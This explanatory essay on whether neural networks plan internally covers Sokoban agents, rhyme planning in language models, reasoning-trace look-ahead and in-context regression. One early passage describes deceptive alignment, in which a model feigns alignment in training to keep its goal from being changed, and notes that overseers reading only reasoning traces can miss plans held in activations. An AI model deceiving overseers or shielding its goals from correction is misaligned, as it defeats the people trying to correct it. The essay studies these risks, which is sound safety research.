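*Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), FAR.AI's article on its first Sokoban study, describes the study as a step towards detecting mesa-optimizers automatically, understanding their goals, and modifying those goals or the planning procedure. Small game networks are useful for practising this because researchers can check each finding against what the agent does next.

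The experiment with the two routes is a small success of this kind. The researchers inferred from the weights that the agent keeps the first path to connect, built a level where this rule conflicts with the reward, and found that the agent behaved as they had predicted. However, they tested only one level and wrote the contents of the agent's memory themselves. In a more demanding test, researchers would train several agents on levels that leave the objective ambiguous, like the mazes where every door is red, and then predict from the weights alone what each agent will pursue once the ambiguity is removed.

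The Sokoban agent usually returns to a better plan once researchers stop forcing a poor one, which is useful when the goal is good. But a planner with a bad goal would presumably recover just as well, so researchers would have to find and change whatever produces the plans, not just delete a harmful one. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that reading a model's goals could also be useful outside safety, because researchers could check whether those goals are being satisfied, which would matter if the model were a moral patient.

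Experiments on game networks can't test deceptive alignment, the form of misalignment that worries many researchers most. Hubinger and colleagues describe a deceptively aligned mesa-optimizer as one that understands the base objective and pursues it only as a means to its own ends. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that once such a model realizes it is in training, it can act aligned to protect its own objective from change.

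The Sokoban agent's input is a picture of a 10-by-10 board, its actions are moves in four directions, and the part of its procedure that predicts consequences represents how the agent and boxes move between squares. It has no basis for such an understanding because it receives no information about training, overseers or its own weights. Its lack of deception is therefore no evidence about systems that have such information.

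The methods may also be hard to apply to deceptive systems. Researchers could trust the arrows in the Sokoban agent's memory because they checked them against the agent's later moves. A deceptive system would behave as its overseers hoped during testing, so its moves would seem to confirm the wrong account of its goal.

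## Whether language models plan ahead internally

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It produces each token in one forward pass, then adds the token to its input and runs again. Many models write out a reasoning trace before they answer, and anyone with access to the trace can read a plan written there. A plan could also exist only in the activations, like the Sokoban agent's, and an overseer who read only the trace would miss it.

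A language model can write out a long line of play that has no effect on its move, and it can internally select a word several tokens before writing it. Evidence about a model's written planning is therefore weak evidence about its internal planning, and vice versa.

### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

The best-known case of internal planning in a language model comes from poetry. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised most of this line and chosen a rhyme only at the last word, and the researchers expected to find that it had.

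The researchers replaced the model's feed-forward layers with a substitute built from 30 million simpler features, then traced which features led to the word "rabbit". Some of the important features were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", and the "rabbit" features later raised the probability of that word at the end of the line.

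The "rabbit" features also promoted the word "like", through features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break in the original model, this part of the line changed to wording that suited "habit". A word the model had not yet written therefore affected the words leading up to it. This is look-ahead, as in the Sokoban corridor levels.

In a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the new line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line ending in "light", for example, injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The line makes sense and leads naturally to its last word, but it doesn't rhyme with "light". The injection was evidently strong enough to override the rhyme, so the 70% figure shows how much control the line break can have rather than how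 much it normally has. In the carrot poem, similar edits at other tokens had no effect.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their features may have missed some of the plans. They also say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to present successes. The result is good evidence that this model can plan a rhyme, but it provides little evidence about how often the model plans in general.

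"Rabbit" and "habit" are both active in the model at once and one of them wins, much as two routes compete in the Sokoban agent's memory. The experiments don't show that the model compares the two by computing what line each word would lead to and selects the word that gives the better one. "Rabbit" could win simply because the first line mentions a carrot.

### Planning forward and planning backward

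Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, proposed a stricter test for planning in language models. An internal representation of a future word has to meet two conditions:

1. It causes the model to write that word later (forward planning).
2. It causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning).

A model that continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so this example meets only the first condition.

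Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the simplest task, the model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". Choosing "an" over "a" requires the model to have information about the word that follows. The two smallest models always wrote "a", and only the largest wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it.

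In the larger models, features for "accountant" were active before the article. Setting such features to zero made the models worse at writing "an", and multiplying the features by five made the models much better at it, even the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models that often failed without this change. The effect became much weaker when the researchers froze the model's other features, so the planned word seems to act mostly through other features that select the article, rather than by raising the probability of "an" directly.

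This is planning one word ahead. Rhyming couplets require planning further ahead, and the Qwen models did much less of that. The 14-billion-parameter model found a rhyme for about 60% of 985 first lines. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for another. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, which meets the first condition.

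The researchers removed the last word from each new line and tested whether the remaining words made the new rhyme more likely. With the same steering, the model was about as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original words as after the new ones. The models mostly seem to write the line without much preparation, detect that it is about to end, and then retrieve the sound they need from the first line.

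In a small minority of couplets, however, the researchers found features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" before the model wrote "in the night". When they used these features to steer the models in ordinary prose, the larger models sometimes built a suitable phrase around the word. This suggests planning over a few words, but the result depended on how strongly the researchers steered.

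### Fourteen models and the line break

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters, plan rhymes at the line break, as Claude 3.5 Haiku may do. They first trained probes to predict the last word of the second line from activations at the line break. They compared these with probes at the first word the model wrote after the break, because information that merely accumulates as the model reads should be at least as easy to find there.

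The probes at the line break did better, and their advantage grew with model size. In the Gemma family, it rose from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. In the other two families, it was clear only in the largest model. On general text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the models seem to store this information because they are writing a rhyme.

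Ma and Rui then used activation patching to test whether the models use it. They took pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied activations from one run into the other. If the copied activations matter, a line that would have rhymed with "fright" should rhyme with "fear" instead. The table gives the share of lines that switched to the new rhyme when they replaced the activations at every layer.

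| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only one of the 14 models in which the line break had much effect on the rhyme. The highest rate among the others was 7%. These other models seem to attend to the rhyming word itself when they produce the rhyme, as Hanna and Ameisen found in their Qwen models. Most of the information that the probes found at the line break has no detectable effect on the rhyme. The Sokoban agent's movement arrows showed the same gap between what a network represents and what it uses.

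In Gemma-3-27B, the position that most affects the rhyme shifts from the last word to the line break at around layer 30 of 62. Five attention heads carry most of the rhyme information between these positions. Replacing only what these heads carry switched the rhyme in 57% of cases, close to the 63% from replacing everything at the line break in the single best layer. The same test with randomly chosen heads had no effect.

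The 67% figure is rough because the experiment used only five pairs of lines and the effect varied widely between them. The experiment also doesn't show that Gemma chooses a particular word in advance, because Ma and Rui counted any word with the new sound as a success. At the line break, Gemma may represent only "rhymes with fear", not "appear". They also didn't test whether the patch changed the middle of the line to prepare for its ending. The evidence for Claude 3.5 Haiku is stronger on both points, although it comes from fewer kinds of comparison and a single model.

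### How many steps fit into one forward pass

Rhymes are a limited test of planning because a model can find one without working through a sequence of steps. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) used planning problems of controlled depth, where scoring above chance requires several steps of planning within a single forward pass. Each model trained on problems of one depth and received a learning signal only when it carried out every step correctly, so it could not learn two steps first and then build up to three.

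Small transformers trained from scratch and pretrained language models both discovered deeper planning strategies than earlier work had suggested, but these still fell well short of what such networks can carry out. In earlier research, small transformers trained on gradually harder problems planned at least 15 steps ahead almost perfectly in one pass. The main obstacle therefore seems to be discovering the procedure during training, rather than the network's capacity to carry it out.

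A theoretical result also suggests that there is plenty of room. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a way for a transformer with k layers to carry out depth-first search on a graph, with a look-ahead of

1 + 2^(k−3)

steps. Six layers would give 9 steps and ten layers 129. The tree-climbing transformer that Brinkmann and colleagues studied could follow only five steps with its six layers, apart from the partial chains it joined together. The paper also proves that training by gradient descent can find its construction, but only with suitably chosen examples of written-out reasoning. Neither result shows that a language model trained on ordinary text has learned such a procedure.

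### Look-ahead in written reasoning

A model that writes a reasoning trace doesn't have to fit its whole plan into one forward pass. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, studied such traces in four-in-a-row, a two-player game played by placing pieces anywhere on a 4-by-9 board. They ran a tournament among 27 models and analysed the 14 whose full traces were available. They used GPT-5 to convert 9,696 traces into search trees, which record every move and reply the model wrote about.

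Models that searched more tended to win more. GPT-OSS-120B played better at high reasoning effort than at medium, with the same weights. On average, though, the models' search trees reached a maximum depth of only 1.78 moves, counting each player's turn separately. Earlier research estimated a depth of four to six moves for people playing the same game. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because psychologists had to infer the human trees from people's choices.

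The more surprising result is that the deeper moves hardly mattered. Chen and colleagues tried to predict each model's choice from its tree, giving every position s the value

V(s) = (1 − γ)·h(s) + γ·(best value among the positions that follow)

Here h(s) scores the position by simple patterns, such as three pieces in a row, and "best" means best for whichever player is to move. With γ at 1, the choice depends entirely on the positions at the end of each line of play, as in a standard tree search. With γ at 0, it depends only on the position right after the first move. The best-fitting γ was close to 0 for every language model. For people, by contrast, a model with tree search had predicted moves better than a short-sighted one.

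The researchers also edited the traces of three models and had them choose again. Removing everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of cases, while removing the largest discussion of a rejected move changed it in about 1% or fewer. The trace therefore affects the decision. But when only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences were restored, the choice changed in just 2.5% to 4.5% of cases. Restoring the deeper analysis as well lowered that rate by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

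This is good evidence that these models choose moves mainly from the shallow part of their written analysis. It doesn't exclude look-ahead in the activations, since a model given a shortened trace could work out some of the missing consequences internally before answering. A paragraph about a move's immediate consequences might also contain a conclusion from deeper analysis elsewhere. The models date from around 2025, and stronger ones may make better use of what they write.

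Written look-ahead can also be wrong about the board. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used reinforcement learning to train three small language models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, to play tic-tac-toe. The best one went from choosing an optimal move 8% of the time to about 76%. In one of its traces, it was playing O in this position:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| O | O | X |
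| X | X | – |
| – | O | X |

The model, playing O, wrote that it should take the middle square on the right "to force a win", because its opponent would then have to block in the centre. But the centre was already taken, and the position was lost because X could complete a line on either of the two empty squares and O could block only one. The move still counted as optimal because O had no better one. Nagar and Tan give a few examples showing that a good move can accompany a false plan, but they do not report how often this happens.

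Probes of the model's activations could identify whose turn it was and the stage of the game perfectly, both before and after training. They were much worse at distinguishing strategic situations, such as a guaranteed win or a need to block. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.686 before training and 0.684 after. Training made the model much better at choosing moves but did not make these situations any easier for the probes to distinguish. However, the probes read the activations at the end of the prompt, so they would have missed anything the model worked out while writing its trace.

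### Plans before and after reasoning

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared activations from before and after a reasoning trace. Their agent, the open language model GPT-OSS-20B, received a grid with walls as text and moved towards a goal one square at a time. The researchers trained a small decoder to predict the agent's next ten actions all at once, so that it couldn't base later predictions on earlier ones.

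The decoder predicted the agent's next action 41.5% of the time before the agent had reasoned and 66.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. However, it became less accurate on longer sequences. It predicted all of the first five actions correctly in 7.3% of cases before reasoning, and in fewer cases afterwards. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the activations hold a rough plan of the route at first, and that reasoning shifts them towards the next action.

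Random guessing would get five actions right about 0.1% of the time, but that is a weak baseline. On an open grid, a shortest route to a goal on the upper right uses only moves up and to the right, so a decoder given only the direction of the goal would often predict several steps correctly. The 7.3% may therefore reflect information about where the goal is more than a plan for getting there.

There is also no evidence yet that the agent uses the information the decoder extracts. In preliminary patching experiments, replacing a single layer's activations at the tokens where the probes had worked did not change the agent's actions. Patching had an effect only when it replaced every layer's activations at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or the token just before the action. Of the three claims about planning, this study supports only the first, that the network represents something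 about its future moves, and the support is weak for moves beyond the next few.

### Fitting a regression inside a forward pass

Some researchers use "mesa-optimization" for something quite different from planning. Language models can learn from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. Oswald and colleagues' 2023 claim about regression offers a partial explanation of it.

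Suppose a prompt contains the pairs (1, 3), (2, 6) and (4, 12), followed by the number 5. The rule is to multiply by 3, so the answer is 15. A network could find it by fitting a line y = wx to the examples, which means choosing w to make this error small:

L(w) = ½ Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)²

Gradient descent starting from w = 0 takes a first step to w = η Σ xᵢyᵢ, where η is the step size. The prediction for a new input x is then

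η Σ yᵢ·(xᵢ·x)

An attention layer can compute a sum of this form. It compares the new input with each example, which gives xᵢ·x, and uses the results to weight the examples' answers yᵢ. Here Σ xᵢyᵢ is 63, so a step size of 1/21 gives w = 3 and a prediction of 15. Later layers can take more steps when one isn't enough.

Training has then produced a network that itself reduces an error, and in that sense one optimizer has produced another. But the network chooses between values of w, and the error depends only on how well w fits the examples already in the prompt, not on anything that happens after the network answers. A network that fits a regression perfectly has no reason to prefer one state of the world to another, to protect itself from changes or to mislead an overseer.

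It's also debatable whether this counts as search. The attention layer in the example never computes the error L or tries out several values of w. It evaluates one formula, whose result matches a step of gradient descent. In-context learning could still help a planner, for example by letting it predict what its actions will do in an unfamiliar setting. But the planner would need a separate way of choosing actions, and the worry about misaligned goals is about that part.

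### What carries over from the game networks

Language models can be trained by reward, as the Sokoban agent was, but they first learn to predict existing text. During that stage the training data supplies the correct earlier words, so a model that fails to foresee "accountant" and favours "a" is still given the correct "an" before it has to predict the next word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this weakens the pressure to plan, and that reinforcement learning may strengthen it, because a model then has to continue from its own mistakes. The Sokoban agent also had to do this during training.

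The tic-tac-toe models show that reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee internal planning, but they are a poor test of this suggestion. Nagar and Tan rewarded each move separately, using labels from a perfect search of the game. The models therefore never had to play on from a bad position during training, and like Leela, they learned from search results.

Writing out its reasoning also gives a language model extra computation, much as thinking steps do for the Sokoban agent, because each token takes another forward pass that can use activations from earlier tokens. The Sokoban agent's extra thinking steps refine a plan that has been shown to steer its actions, whereas the four-in-a-row models wrote out lines many moves deep but mostly did not use them to choose their moves.

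The game results were possible largely because the board is fixed, and language models have no equivalent. With the Sokoban agent, researchers knew where to look and had only four directions to test. In a language model, they have to guess both where a plan is and what it is about. Looking at the line break worked in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B but not in 13 other models. Even when Arghal and colleagues gave their agent a grid, its internal map was imprecise. On one size of grid, a linear probe identified only 39.1% of squares correctly and a more complex probe 75.7%, whereas a linear probe can read Othello-GPT's board almost perfectly.

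Language models also lack a single clear goal. The Sokoban agent earns its reward in the same way on every level, while a language model takes its task from the prompt and may have learned other tendencies in training. Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in some of their grids, where there was no door to open. Their language model agent picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one contained a key, the agent picked up the key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suspect it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

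This flexibility makes one part of the mesa-optimizer question easier to study in language models. A prompt can change the task without changing the weights, so the activations must carry some information about the current task, which researchers could look for and edit. But a mesa-optimizer also has to search, and Lindsey and colleagues' experiments don't show whether the model scores "rabbit" against "habit".
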